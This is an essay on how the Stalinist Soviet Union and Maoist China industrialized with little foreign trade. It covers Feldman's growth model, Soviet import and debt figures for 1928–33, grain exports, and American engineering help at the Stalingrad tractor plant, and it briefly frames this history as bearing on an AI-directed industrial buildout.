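# Soviet and Maoist industrialization with little foreign trade, and what it implies for an AI-driven buildout

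## How an economy can industrialize without buying machines abroad

The Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin, from 1928, and China under Mao Zedong, from the early 1950s, both tried to build heavy industry fast while depending little on world markets. Both faced the difficulty that a country without a machine industry needs machines to build one. Steelworks need rolling mills, which are made by engineering works, which in turn need steel and machine tools (machines, such as lathes, that cut or shape metal into parts for other machines). Most latecomers to industry bought their first machines from richer countries. A country that cannot or will not do so has to start with the workshops it already has. A worldwide industrial expansion directed by artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, with no foreign economy to buy machines from.

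Autarky is the condition of trading little or nothing with the rest of the world, by choice or by force. Neither the Soviet Union nor Maoist China was ever fully autarkic, but for long stretches each was a near-closed economy, meaning one whose imports are small relative to its output and make up a small share of its new equipment. The equipment share is more informative, because even a small volume of imports can include the machines that nobody at home knows how to make. Such machines are capital goods, which are machines, structures and equipment used to produce other things, including more machines.

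### What foreign trade supplies

Equipment is the most obvious thing a fast-growing economy gets from abroad. The buyer has a working machine within months instead of spending years building the plant to make it. Erlich (1967), in *Development Strategy and Planning*, traces this point to Marx, who wrote that a country unable to produce the machinery its savings allow buys it from abroad. Trade also brings in materials the country lacks or cannot yet refine, food that frees farm workers for construction, designs, and people who have built similar plants before and know what goes wrong. Exports pay for these imports and allow a factory to be larger than home demand would justify.

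Erlich argues that if a country's exports pay for fewer and fewer machines and its government still wants faster growth, it has to rely more on its own capital-goods industry than it would with good trading prospects. Economists use the term import substitution for replacing imports with goods made at home. The Soviet Communist Party adopted this aim before the first plan existed, when its Fourteenth Congress in December 1925 set the task of turning a country that imports machines into one that produces them, according to the Presidential Library's *The 14th congress, “industrial congress”, of the all-Union Communist party of Bolsheviks*.

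An economy that stops importing machines can still import the knowledge of how to make them. Without that knowledge, it must work out for itself how to make a turbine as well as build one. Knowledge also spreads further than machines do. An imported lathe is one lathe, whereas a set of drawings serves every factory whose engineers can read it, and a foreman who trained abroad can train fifty others. Trade statistics include the lathe but mostly leave out the drawings. Machine imports can fall almost to nothing while factories still produce foreign designs, so judging a country by those imports alone would overstate its independence.

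Soviet officials described this sequence as deliberate. In *Russia's Economic Growth* (1934), Arkady Rozengolts, the commissar for foreign trade, wrote of a plan to import heavily for a limited period to acquire the latest techniques, and then to carry on with few imports. Spending on foreign equipment did fall, from over 600 million rubles in 1931 to roughly 60 million in 1933. But Rozengolts was writing after the drop and gave Stalin personal credit for it, so the text is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 1928. It does show that Soviet leaders saw imports partly as a way to acquire technique. A country that buys few foreign goods can still grow by adopting techniques and designs that richer economies already use, known as catch-up growth, as long as it can get the knowledge.

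### The two countries at the start

Russia and China were both poor and mostly rural, but China was poorer. Harrison (2016), in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*, estimates that average income in the Russian Empire in 1913 was just under $1,500 in 1990 prices, close to the world average and far above China's. Farming and trade made up three fifths of the Russian economy. Output then collapsed during war, revolution and civil war, and took much of the 1920s to recover.

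The Bolsheviks declared a state monopoly of foreign trade in April 1918 and took over large industry, transport and the banks. When Stalin turned to forced industrialization ten years later, a small group of party leaders could therefore decide how much the country invested, what it invested in, and which foreign goods it imported. The Chinese Communist Party, in power from 1949, built similar controls on the Soviet pattern. Stalin (1926) argued that industry should come first because farming could make no further progress without a prompt supply of tractors, machines and manufactured goods.

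A five-year plan combined targets for output, investment and consumption with the large construction projects meant to reach them. The Soviet planning commission, Gosplan, compiled the first one for 1928–32, and a party conference approved it in April 1929. The planners wanted to double national income, treble the output of investment goods and raise consumption per head by two thirds, all at once. Harrison warns against reading the plan as a technical blueprint, because officials ran the economy day to day by bargaining, unforeseen events pushed every plan off course, and the leadership also used the targets to mobilize the population and expose doubters. China's first five-year plan began in 1953.

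### Feldman's two-sector model

In *National Income and Its Growth* (1928), G. A. Feldman, an engineer and economist at Gosplan, worked out how fast an economy could grow without importing machines. Evsey Domar restated the model in English in 1957, and most later accounts follow his version. Feldman assumed a closed economy with as much labour as it could use, and divided it into two sectors, one making capital goods and the other consumer goods. New capital goods can go to either sector, but once installed they can't be moved to the other, because a rolling mill, for example, can't weave cloth.

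Feldman divided the economy into two sectors in an unusual way. The consumer sector includes everything needed to keep consumption at its present level, such as a weaving mill, the plantation that grows its cotton and the replacement of its worn-out looms. The capital-goods sector includes everything that expands production. The consumer sector could therefore continue indefinitely on its own, but it would not grow.

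Because capital cannot move, the government cannot simply decide to save more, as most growth theory assumes it can. Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, explains that the existing machine works and textile mills determine how much of this year's output is machines and how much is cloth. To invest more, the government must first build more machine works, which it can do because it controls where each year's new capital goods go.

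Call the share that goes back into the capital-goods sector *g*. Let *V* be the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. A capital-goods sector with capital *K* produces *K/V* a year and keeps *gK/V* of it. Dividing that addition by *K* gives the sector's growth rate:

growth rate = *g/V*

If *V* is 3 and *g* is 0.3, the sector grows at 10 per cent a year and doubles in about 7 years. Raising *g* to 0.6 increases growth to 20 per cent a year and shortens the doubling time to about 3.5 years.

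The effect on consumers takes longer to show. Erlich imagines an economy with capital of 300 and yearly output of 100, made up of 15 in capital goods and 85 in consumer goods. If growth is treated as continuous, consumer output after *t* years is 85 + 15 × ((1 − *g*)/*g*) × (e^(*gt/V*) − 1), which gives the following figures.

| Year | Capital goods, *g* = 0.3 | Capital goods, *g* = 0.6 | Consumer goods, *g* = 0.3 | Consumer goods, *g* = 0.6 |
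|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 25 | 41 | 108 | 102 |
| 10 | 41 | 111 | 145 | 149 |
| 15 | 67 | 301 | 207 | 276 |
| 20 | 111 | 819 | 309 | 621 |

At the higher share, the output of consumer goods still rises, but for a little over nine years it is lower than it would have been at the lower share. The gap is widest in the sixth year, at about 5 per cent. Total consumption since the start catches up after about twelve and a half years, and by year 20 consumers have twice as much as they would have had at the lower share. All these times are proportional to *V*, the capital needed per unit of output. If *V* were six instead of three, total consumption would take twenty-five years to catch up.

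Consumption never falls in this model. Even if the government puts every new machine back into machine-making (*g* = 1), consumer output stays constant. The famines during the Soviet and Maoist drives must therefore have had causes outside the model.

When *g* is at its maximum of 1, the capital-goods sector grows at 1/*V*, which here is a third a year. Feldman identified this ceiling. It is related to, but simpler than, what economists now call the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy can achieve by reinvesting all its output. The original article uses the ratio of capital in the two sectors instead of *g*. With about 2.1 units of capital per unit of output, raising that ratio from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles steady growth from 8.1 to 16.2 per cent, and further increases in the ratio add progressively less growth.

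### The model against Soviet numbers

A ratio of 3 is close to the Soviet planners' own estimate. Erlich reports that in the first plan's base year the ratio of fixed capital to income was 2.9, which the planners expected to fall to 2.5, and net investment in fixed capital was 16 per cent of income. Dividing 16 by 2.9 gives growth of 5.5 per cent a year, or about 31 per cent over five years, but the plan called for 100 per cent. At that ratio, doubling income in five years would have required net investment of over 40 per cent of income from the start, and the country did not have the factories to make so many machines. Machine building and iron and steel together supplied slightly more than 15 per cent of industrial output. Even if the hypothetical economy in the table put all its investment into producing capital goods, it would need four years to double the share of income it invests.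 Erlich concludes that the targets might have been feasible if the country had already had the capital stock that the plan was supposed to build.

Soviet planners put a smaller share of investment into producer goods than either figure in the example. Allen (1997), in *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*, used official investment tables for 1929–34 to estimate that about 0.16 of non-farm investment went into producer goods. Allen concedes that this looks small compared with the rhetoric, but producer goods had held only 7 per cent of the non-farm capital stock in 1928. The same accounts imply that the sector needed only about 0.8 units of capital per unit of yearly output. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives growth of 20 per cent a year, the same as the fast case in the example but with a quarter of the share. This rate is an upper limit because producer goods here include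 tanks and household durables, which do not add to factory capacity.

A great deal therefore depends on how much capital the machine-making sector itself requires, and the sources disagree about this. Erlich expected it to need more capital per unit of output than the consumer goods sector, because handicraft workers with few tools made so much of what people bought. Allen includes housing, which requires a lot of capital, in the consumer sector, and that alone could explain much of the disagreement.

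*The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization* (Kontorovich 2013) finds no direct evidence that Feldman's work guided Soviet policy. The dates also count against it, since the party gave priority to producer goods in December 1927 and Feldman's article appeared in November 1928. Stalin said he favoured heavy industry for defence, independence from capitalist countries and the building of socialism. *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth* (Hagemann 2022) describes the article more modestly, as putting into mathematical form the idea that faster growth required priority for capital goods. The dispute affects how one interprets Stalin's aims but not the arithmetic, which constrains a government building steelworks to make artillery as much as one building them for later consumption. Steel made into artillery does not help produce more steel.

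### What the model leaves out

If a fraction *d* of capital wears out each year, the growth rate becomes *g/V* − *d*. With 5 per cent lost a year, the slower path in the example grows at 5 per cent instead of 10 and takes about 14 years to double, while the faster one still grows at 15. New plants also take time to build. In Erlich's example, a three-year construction period lowers growth only from 5 to 4.8 per cent, but the loss is larger in a faster-growing economy because more of its capital is tied up in unfinished projects. Around 1928, new Soviet plants took four to five years to build on average. Shortages then lengthened construction further. The iron and steel industry fell behind machine building, factories waiting for metal ran at a fraction of capacity, and *V* rose, although the plan required it to fall.

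Food is the more serious omission. Feldman assumed labour to be available "in any quantity and composition", but a peasant who becomes a bricklayer still has to eat, so someone in the village must grow that food and either sell it or be forced to give it up. Allen had to add farming, migration to the towns and food markets to the model before it could describe the 1930s. Hungry workers also produce less, so past some point, squeezing consumption to invest more lowers output. The supply of surplus peasant labour is also limited. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, also by Allen, dates the later slowdown to the period after this labour had run out, and attributes it to disastrous investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military.

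A workforce of a million former peasants would include few toolmakers. Planners could order a plant and assign workers to it much faster than anyone could train people to run it.

Feldman's model divides the economy into two sectors, but coal, electricity and freight transport serve both. Weitzman faults the model for exaggerating how hard it is to move capital between sectors. A railway, for example, can carry cement as easily as flour. A government can therefore raise investment faster than the table allows by sending coal and wagons to steelworks instead of cotton mills. Consumer output can then fall, which it could not do in Feldman's model. Domestic reallocation cannot supply materials that the country does not have or cannot refine.

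The model's last omission is the difference between kinds of machine, which brings back the problem of getting the first ones. Because the model treats all capital goods as interchangeable, an economy with many simple lathes appears able to make large turbines. In practice, making each kind of machine requires particular other machines, and *g/V* only multiplies what already exists. If a necessary machine is missing, engineers must spend years improvising it or the country must buy it abroad. The import share of Soviet investment, 12 to 14 per cent even at its peak in 1929–31, is therefore a poor guide to how much depended on imports.

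Judging any actual case therefore depends more on its history than on the arithmetic. We need to know what came from abroad, including drawings and engineers as well as machines, how fast output grew, whether it kept growing once those supplies stopped, and who bore the hardship. Feldman's model has every consumer wait a few years for a larger supply of goods, but in the Soviet Union and China party leaders decided who would wait, and some of those people went without food.

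## How the Soviet Union paid for foreign machines, 1928–1932

The first five-year plan, which officially ran from October 1928 to the end of 1932, raised Soviet imports for three years before they collapsed. *Foreign Trade in the U.S.S.R.* (1934), written for British readers by J. D. Yanson, a former chairman of the Soviet trading company in London, gives the customs figures in millions of gold rubles. Soviet statisticians calculated these values by converting world market prices at the ruble's official gold parity. Ten gold rubles were worth a little more than a pound sterling.

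| Year | Exports | Imports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 924 | 881 | +43 |
| 1930 | 1,036 | 1,059 | −22 |
| 1931 | 811 | 1,106 | −295 |
| 1932 | 564 | 699 | −135 |
| 1933 | 496 | 348 | +148 |

Over 1931 and 1932 together, during the worst years of the Depression, the Soviet Union imported 429 million rubles more than it exported. In 1933 it halved its imports again and ran a trade surplus.

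Equipment and metals made up 73 per cent of imports in 1931. Equipment of all kinds, from machine parts to tractors, cost 543 million rubles, and metals cost another 265 million. Imports of raw materials for light industry, mainly cotton and wool, fell from 267 million rubles in 1927–28 to 88 million in 1931. Lower world prices explain some of that drop, but the government had also shifted foreign currency from supplying textile mills to buying machines.

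### Checking the commissar's figures

Rozengolts, the trade commissar, reported that equipment imports fell from over 600 million gold rubles in 1931 to 270 million in 1932 and roughly 60 million in 1933. In the customs table in the same text, the lines for machines, farm machinery and tractors add up to 596 million for 1931, which roughly matches his figure, but to 136 million for 1933, with machines alone at 131 million. He did not explain the discrepancy.

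The higher figure looks more reliable. Yanson wrote that the make-up of imports stayed much the same between 1932 and 1933. Equipment was 39 per cent of imports in 1932, and its share in 1933 would be 39 per cent at 136 million but only 17 per cent at 60 million. Machine imports therefore probably fell by about three quarters in two years, rather than by nine tenths.

All these numbers come from the Soviet customs service, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. American trade data give some independent support for the scale of the buying. *Commerce and demolition in Tsarist and Soviet Russia* (Woodruff, 2005) reports that the Soviet Union bought more than a quarter of United States exports of industrial machinery in 1931.

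Rozengolts also claimed that the Soviet share of machinery exports from nine leading countries rose from 17 per cent in 1928–29 to 45 or even 50 per cent in 1932. The share rose mostly because other customers bought less. By his own figures, the Soviet Union spent about 270 million rubles on equipment in both 1929 and 1932. If spending was level while the share nearly trebled, the nine countries' total machinery exports must have fallen by almost two thirds. This is plausible, since Yanson's figures for the trade of ninety countries fall by 61 per cent over the same years.

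Dependence on imports is clearer in the figures for lathes. Soviet factories installed 70,000 imported lathes under the first plan, and Soviet-made lathes were only 38 per cent of the total, which implies about 43,000 out of 113,000. Rozengolts presented the 38 per cent as progress, and it was up from 30 per cent in the 1920s and 22 per cent before the First World War.

As Yanson described it, the Soviet Union first imported tractors, then machines for making tractors, and later lathes and machines for making those machines. Each step could save a great deal of foreign currency. Rozengolts put total spending on foreign tractors at more than 225 million rubles, and spending on imported equipment for the tractor factories at 75 to 80 million. An independent estimate for three of the factories is 69 million. The factories' imported equipment cost about as much as one year's tractor imports at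 the 1931 rate, and by 1933 those imports had almost stopped. This comparison excludes the domestic steel, buildings and labour that the factories needed.

The ratio of imported equipment to investment is more misleading. Rozengolts stated that the country had invested 50 billion rubles in basic industries during the first plan and imported almost 2 billion rubles' worth of equipment, or 4 per cent. But the 2 billion is in gold rubles at world prices, while the 50 billion is in domestic rubles, which paid for bricks, wages and Soviet machines at Soviet prices. No foreign supplier would have accepted domestic rubles at the official parity. A gold ruble bought much more equipment than a domestic one, so the ratio makes the imports look too small.

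Imports made up 12 to 14 per cent of investment in 1929–31, when their share peaked. This is at least three times the 4 per cent figure, though part of the difference comes from leaving out 1932, when imports were already falling. Imports made up a larger share of new machinery than of total investment, because investment also includes buildings and site work, which hardly any country imports.

### Grain, timber and oil

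Grain, the best-known Soviet export of these years, was not the largest earner. The table combines Yanson's values, in millions of gold rubles, with grain tonnages from Nazarenko and Bashkin's *Cereal Crops Export in Early 1930s in the Context of the Famine of 1932–1933* (2016).

| Year | Grain, million tonnes | Grain | Timber | Oil | Furs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 0.18 | 23 | 153 | 138 | 107 |
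| 1930 | 4.76 | 207 | 170 | 157 | 77 |
| 1931 | 5.06 | 158 | 114 | 116 | 56 |
| 1932 | 1.76 | 57 | 78 | 105 | 42 |

Over the four years, timber and oil exports each earned about 515 million rubles, and grain earned 445 million. Grain mattered so much because the government could increase grain exports quickly. Between 1929 and 1930, grain earnings rose by 184 million rubles while total export earnings rose by 113 million. Without the extra grain, export earnings would have fallen in the year they were most needed for the plan.

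The reliance on grain exports was largely improvised. The export plan for 1929/30 did not mention grain (Dohan 1976, *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934*), and in 1928 the country had imported almost as much grain as it exported. Then the 1930 harvest reached a record, officially 83.5 million tonnes, while the government was forcing peasants into collective farms, which gave it direct control of grain. State procurement rose from 10.8 million tonnes in 1928 to 22.1 million in 1930. In 1931 the harvest fell to an official 69.5 million tonnes, yet the state took slightly more than the year before, about a third of the crop.

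Writing to his close colleague Vyacheslav Molotov in August 1930, Stalin demanded that officials raise grain exports to at least 3 million poods (about 49,000 tonnes) a day, or the country would risk being left without its new steel and engineering works. Some officials at the trade commissariat wanted to wait for a better price. Stalin replied that waiting required currency reserves, which the country did not have, and that American grain would flood the market in about six weeks.

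In 1931 wheat sold for about 35 per cent less than in August 1930 and for half its 1929 price. The Soviet Union shipped 6 per cent more grain in 1931 than in 1930 but earned 24 per cent less from it. By September Stalin had changed course. He complained to another colleague, Lazar Kaganovich, that the Politburo was pushing grain exports when buyers paid next to nothing, and that it proposed to hold back butter and eggs, which paid better.

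### Borrowing against the harvest

The Soviet Union bought machines on credit, so it could import them before it had earned enough from exports to pay for them. The Bolsheviks had repudiated the tsarist government's debts and could not raise long-term loans on foreign capital markets, so most of their credit was short-term and came from the firms selling the equipment. Foreign governments sometimes guaranteed these sales. Germany had guaranteed Soviet orders in the mid-1920s, under a credit of 300 million marks repayable in two to four years, and Britain extended its export guarantees to Soviet trade at the end of 1929.

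Such credit was expensive. Investors who bought the promissory notes of Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, discounted them at 27 per cent before conditions eased in 1934. Rozengolts complained in 1933 that suppliers had also inflated their prices, so the import figures may overstate what the machines cost in their home markets.

Grain exports earned money and also gave the Soviet Union access to this credit. The state grain exporter, Exportkhleb, could borrow abroad against grain still in Soviet ports, usually up to about 12 million rubles, and repay after selling it. Woodruff quotes Stalin as saying in 1930, "If we can export grain, the credits will come". This helps to explain why the Soviet Union kept exporting grain as prices fell. A seller would normally hold back stock when prices are falling, but a debtor with payments due has to sell more to raise the same sum, and lenders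 watch the shipments. Tsarist ministers had pushed grain onto weak markets for similar reasons.

The arrangement worked best between July and September, when the harvest began and the new crop became collateral. It was most strained in the spring, when shipments dwindled and Exportkhleb had to repay what it had borrowed. A poor harvest therefore reduced both current sales and the next round of loans.

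### Why imports collapsed after 1931

Foreign governments began restricting Soviet goods in 1930. France and Belgium introduced special licences that October, and Canada, Austria and several countries in south-eastern Europe followed within months. The United States imposed temporary embargoes on goods including lumber, matches and manganese, and admitted timber only with proof that convicts had not produced it. Western producers accused Moscow of dumping, meaning selling below cost or below the normal price. Yanson answered that Soviet goods made up only about 2 per cent of world exports, too little to disrupt the world market, and that a country desperate for currency had good reason to seek the highest price. Neither point rules out selling below cost, and Stalin's letters show that his government was willing to accept almost any price in 1930.

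Export prices also fell faster than machine prices, so the Soviet Union had to export more grain, timber or oil to buy each machine. Repaying the debts for earlier machines took more exports too, because the sums owed stayed fixed while export prices fell.

By the highest estimates that Dohan reports, the debt repayments due in 1932 and 1933 exceeded the Soviet Union's export earnings, even before it bought any new machines. Repayments due rose from 582 million rubles in 1932 to about 625 million in 1933, roughly half of the latter owed to Germany, while export earnings fell from 564 million to 496 million.

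Most of the cut in imports can be traced to this debt. Between 1931 and 1933 imports fell by 758 million rubles. Lower export earnings account for 315 million of that. The other 442 million, nearly three fifths of the fall, reflects the change from a trade deficit of 295 million in 1931 to a surplus of 148 million in 1933. Even with steady export earnings, the Soviet Union would have had to cut imports sharply once lenders wanted repayment.

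Grain exports could not close the gap a second time. In January 1932 the Politburo, the party's top committee, approved a plan to export 6.2 million tonnes of grain that year. Within weeks it was cancelling shipments as reports of crop failure came in from the east. Monthly exports fell from 286,000 tonnes in January to 3,000 in June, and the government spent scarce foreign currency on grain from Persia, China, Canada and Australia. It cut its export target for the 1932 harvest from 2.7 million tonnes in September to 1.64 million in December, and exported 1.36 million. Nazarenko and Bashkin take these cuts as evidence that exports did not cause the famine of 1932–33. Their reading conflicts with Woodruff's account of officials taking grain for export from starving peasants.

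By then the government was budgeting foreign currency monthly. From July 1932 to June 1933 it planned to receive 581 million rubles and pay out 600 million. Exportkhleb, which had brought in close to a third of all foreign currency in 1931, contributed about 63 million. In the second quarter of 1933 it paid out more than it earned.

The country nevertheless paid its debts. In December 1933 Stalin put the remaining debt at a little over 450 million rubles, down from 1,400 million two years earlier (*Talk with Mr. Duranty, Correspondence of The New York Times*, 1933). His comparison exaggerates the repayment, because the earlier figure probably included about 400 million for items such as machines ordered but not yet delivered. The actual debt at the end of 1931 was probably nearer 1,000 million.

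A reduction of some 550 million rubles is still large, and trade accounts for little of it, because the 1933 surplus was barely larger than the 1932 deficit. Dohan lists other likely means but notes that the details are uncertain. The government shipped precious metals, sold goods it had already stored abroad, and ran shops at home that took foreign currency. Britain and the United States devalued their currencies, which shrank any debt owed in pounds or dollars. Stalin put gold output at just over 100 million rubles a year. If the mines produced that much in both years and the state shipped all of it, gold would have covered well under half of the reduction.

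### Did Soviet leaders want to stop trading?

For a long time, most Western accounts held that Stalin imported machines in order to end imports, and that imports fell after 1931 because the plan was succeeding. There is evidence for this. Before the plan began, Stalin warned that a country that had to import its equipment had no security against becoming an appendage of the capitalist system. The journalist Gareth Jones, writing as foreign orders shrank, also thought the plan aimed at independence from the rest of the world, but he thought it had missed that aim because Soviet-made machines were so poor and specialists so scarce. Khanin (2022) emphasizes the leaders' conviction that war with hostile countries was inevitable, which would have made any dependence on foreign suppliers look dangerous.

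Dohan argues instead that the planners did not foresee the collapse of trade and could not control its causes. Sanchez-Sibony also blames the Depression in *Depression Stalinism* (2014). He draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that the world market's inability to absorb Russian farm produce had forced the country "reluctantly into the paths of self-sufficiency".

The two views imply different trade targets. If the leadership wanted to withdraw from world markets, its plans should show imports shrinking once the new factories opened. Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, the head of Gosplan, did write in January 1928 that the plan counted on little outside help. But in *The Five Years Plan of National Economy* (1928) he also called exports the economy's weakest spot, which sounds more as if he expected a shortage of currency than as if he wanted to do without foreign goods. Many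 Soviet economists still expected total imports to grow in 1930, even as particular items dropped out. Under such a policy, import substitution changes what a country buys abroad, but its total imports may keep growing. The early results fit this. The government planned to import 12,000 tractors in 1929/30 and imported 23,000 for its farms in 1930.

The January 1932 grain export target of 6.2 million tonnes also supports this, since it was more than the country had exported in either 1930 or 1931. But it is not conclusive, because a government that wanted to pay off its creditors and then stop buying would also have tried to export as much as possible.

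Officials' later statements are harder to use as evidence, because most of them were bargaining. Yanson denied that Moscow had wanted trade to shrink in 1932, and expected imports to grow again. Rozengolts declared that the country no longer needed foreign machines, but he also denied favoring autarky and offered to consider buying more if lenders provided long loans at low interest. At a conference in London in 1933, the foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, offered a billion dollars of orders on similar terms. Each had something to gain, since a buyer who seems not to need the goods gets a better price, and Yanson was writing for a country whose credit Moscow wanted.

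By 1938 the official account had changed. The Soviet writer D. D. Mishustin attributed the fall in exports to the growth of industry and demand at home. By then, blaming the world crisis had become associated with Stalin's exiled rival Leon Trotsky. Dohan points out that the sources Western scholars used to show that the fall in trade was deliberate policy mostly date from after 1931 or became prominent only then. One of them is the 1925 party congress resolution on turning the Soviet Union from an importer of machines into a producer of them. The resolution was controversial when it passed and was one of several important ones. Soviet publications only later called it the party's most important directive. It is good evidence that party leaders wanted a machine industry, but not that they planned the collapse in trade.

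In December 1933 Stalin asked the new American ambassador, William Bullitt, for 200,000 tons of used steel rails, as a matter of extreme urgency. Bullitt's telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, records that he explained no credit was possible until Moscow settled its old debts to the United States. The following year Rozengolts boasted that the country could make any machine. Rails are not machines, but the request is more revealing than the speeches, because a government that had given up foreign goods by choice would not have sought used rails on credit.

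The Depression therefore explains the timing and depth of the cut better than a plan for autarky does. It explains less well why trade stayed low. The discount on Amtorg's notes had dropped to 10 per cent by February 1934, and within two years Germany and Czechoslovakia were offering long-term loans at low interest, yet Soviet trade stagnated. Dohan doesn't estimate how large trade would have been in better conditions, and acknowledges that the economist Franklyn Holzman and others have asked whether Soviet-type economies are biased against trade whatever the conditions.

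Some Soviet writers in the early 1930s distinguished autarky from economic independence, which they defined as the ability to reduce foreign dealings and keep growing. Stalin had wanted that ability since before the plan. The debts of 1931 forced the government to rely on it while workers at many of the new factories were still learning how to produce.

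## American plants and engineers in the first five-year plan

Along with machines, the Soviet government bought the knowledge of how to use them, usually through technical assistance contracts, which paid a foreign firm to supply designs, training and engineers. In the 1920s the government had let some Western manufacturers set up and run their own plants in the country. Under the first plan, according to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, it instead bought whole factories, had foreigners start them up, and then handed them to Soviet managers. American firms won many of the best-known orders.

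| Plant | Main foreign firms and advisers | Imported equipment, million gold rubles | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalingrad tractor plant | Albert Kahn, International Harvester | 35 | 50,000 tractors a year |
| Gorky car plant | Ford, Austin Company | 40 | 100,000 cars and trucks a year |
| Dnieper dam | Hugh Cooper, Newport News Shipbuilding, General Electric | 30 | nine turbines of 85,000 horsepower |
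| Magnitogorsk steelworks | Arthur McKee, Koppers | not listed | eight blast furnaces |

The equipment figures come from *Russia's Economic Growth*, where Rozengolts listed seven large plants but left out Magnitogorsk. Imported equipment for the seven cost 190 million gold rubles, less than a tenth of the almost 2 billion that he said the country spent on imported equipment during the plan. Most imported machines therefore went to factories that few histories describe. The famous plants are better evidence of how foreign techniques reached Soviet workers than of how the money was spent.

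### Copying the Fordson

In 1923, before the Soviet Union bought tractor factories, engineers at the Putilov works in Petrograd took apart a Fordson, Ford's small farm tractor, and copied it piece by piece. Putilov was an old works that also made locomotives and railway cars. Black (2002), in *Answering for Bacchanalia*, gives its tractor output as five in the first year, 73 in 1924/25, 422 in 1925/26 and a little over 1,000 in 1927/28. At a May Day parade in 1924, one of the first copies poured out black smoke, broke down after several blocks and was towed the rest of the way. Putilov's technicians fixed many of the original defects, but newspapers kept reporting faulty valves, poor assembly and frequent breakdowns.

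An engineer who takes a tractor apart can measure every part but cannot tell from the parts how far each dimension can vary before the engine fails, how the maker hardened the steel, or which machines cut the metal and in what order. Ford's low costs depended on the machines and the order of work, which the engineers could learn only at the factory. Black does not trace particular defects to gaps in knowledge, and worn machinery could also have produced bad valves. But the director, Vasily Grachev, evidently thought something was missing, because in the spring of 1929 he took a group of specialists to Detroit to study Ford's methods. With help from Ford's engineers, they worked out that Putilov could make 10,000 tractors a year in two shifts if it bought 317 American machines and built a new foundry, forge and machine shops.

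Buying machines had already proved insufficient at Putilov. Government inspectors who visited in June 1928 found that new equipment had arrived without assembly instructions and that some of it lacked the cutting tools it needed. State planners had ordered the equipment without consulting the factory. Many machines stood rusting in the yard because the tractor shop had no room for them. The shop had equipment meant eventually to produce 5,000 tractors a year, but the foundry and forge could supply parts for only 1,200.

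The copy was a partial success. Putilov made 3,050 tractors in 1928/29, beating a target that Grachev had called impossible. The government took this as proof that managers were too cautious and raised the next year's target to 10,000 and then 12,000, although the new foundry could not start work until the second half of 1930. Putilov then missed its quota seven months in a row. The secret police arrested the technical director for "wrecking", meaning deliberate sabotage, and Grachev lost his post in September 1930.

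Even a perfect copy of the Fordson would have had limited use, because the tractor was built for different farms and fuel supplies. It was often too light to plough Russian soil deeply enough, and it burned benzene, which was scarce.

### The Stalingrad tractor plant

Gipromez, a Soviet design institute, drew the first plans for the Stalingrad tractor plant without foreign help. The plant was to make 10,000 tractors a year. In December 1928 the government raised the target to 40,000 and ordered a redesign, and the officials in charge of industry turned to American firms. None would take on the whole plant. The firm of Albert Kahn, a Detroit architect who had designed Ford's largest factories, designed the buildings for the three main shops and calculated how much power and fuel the plant would need. Specialist firms designed the foundry, the stamping shop and the heat-treatment shops, and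 International Harvester supplied the tractor design. Soviet engineers in the United States worked on the forge and the foundry. Kahn's firm did not design most of the production processes, though historians often call Stalingrad a Kahn plant.

In July 1929 the Politburo moved the opening date forward from the end of 1931 to the end of 1930. In November, before the walls were complete, it raised the capacity to 50,000. The American engineers said they could not guarantee the new dates. Officials at the Soviet building organization also had doubts. The government dismissed its deputy director as a wrecker and gave the main shops to another organization. John Calder, an American who had been a field engineer on Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, ran construction there. He and his American assistants managed the work on site rather than just advising, because that organization had never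 built anything similar.

Construction went faster than the Americans had proposed. They had allowed 375 days for the foundry, which took 191, and 345 days for the machine and assembly shop, which took 264. The steel frames came ready-made from the United States, and the workforce grew from about 1,200 in October 1928 to more than 17,000 in April 1930. The site needed at least 200 glaziers and had 15, so brigades of young Communists glazed the main shops at about 20 degrees below zero.

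The plant opened in June 1930, in time for a party congress. Six or seven weeks earlier it had only about a quarter of its equipment. To have tractors to show the congress, workers made the parts by hand with files. Management had ordered 25 of these handmade tractors but stopped after four.

By December more than 90 per cent of the equipment in the main shops was in place, but the tool and repair shops were still short of machines. The most serious shortage was steel. The plant needed 260 shapes and sizes, but the nearby Red October steelworks accepted orders for only 103. The quality was so poor that the tractor plant's director, V. I. Ivanov, would not put the metal under the stamping presses in case it broke the dies. Buyers took whatever steel they could find, and the repair shops used their large lathes to cut it down to size. This kept the assembly line supplied, but it occupied machines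 and mechanics needed for repairs.

Four out of five workers at the plant had less than a year's experience, and most were under 25. The plant's 3,000 machines broke down about 6,000 times in eight months, an average of twice each. Of the 3,230 breakdowns in the first quarter of 1931, the plant blamed 652, or a fifth, on poor maintenance or careless handling. According to one American engineer, several milling machines that had cost more than $27,000 each were badly damaged because there were no rags to wipe off the oil. Ivanov put the cost of repairs at 750,000 rubles a year, while experts writing for an industrial newspaper estimated that it had already reached 4.5 million by May 1931.

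Another American, who had spent years at Ford, reported that the assembly line ran only about a third of the working time. Some part was always missing, and the plant kept almost no stocks. When one shop fell behind, everyone rushed to help it and neglected the others.

Ivanov thought that defective parts were an unavoidable stage, and said that the more there were at the beginning, the sooner and better the plant would work. Workers do spoil some metal while learning to run a milling machine, but these workers were also wearing out the machines. The plant's report for 1932 described equipment so worn that it was hard to believe it had run for only a year and a half to two years. In Feldman's terms, an untrained workforce raises the rate at which capital wears out, and much of the capital here had been bought with foreign currency.

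### Three hundred Americans

More than 300 Americans worked at Stalingrad in May 1930, and estimates of the peak range up to 400. They came to set up the machines, organize production and teach, but many arrived before there was anything to set up. Administrators moved them from one department to another, and some Soviet engineers treated them as intruders. A later director joked that a third of them were pharmacists, a third were barbers, and only the rest had anything to do with production. He added that when foreigners worked badly, it was mostly because people at the plant did not know how to use them.

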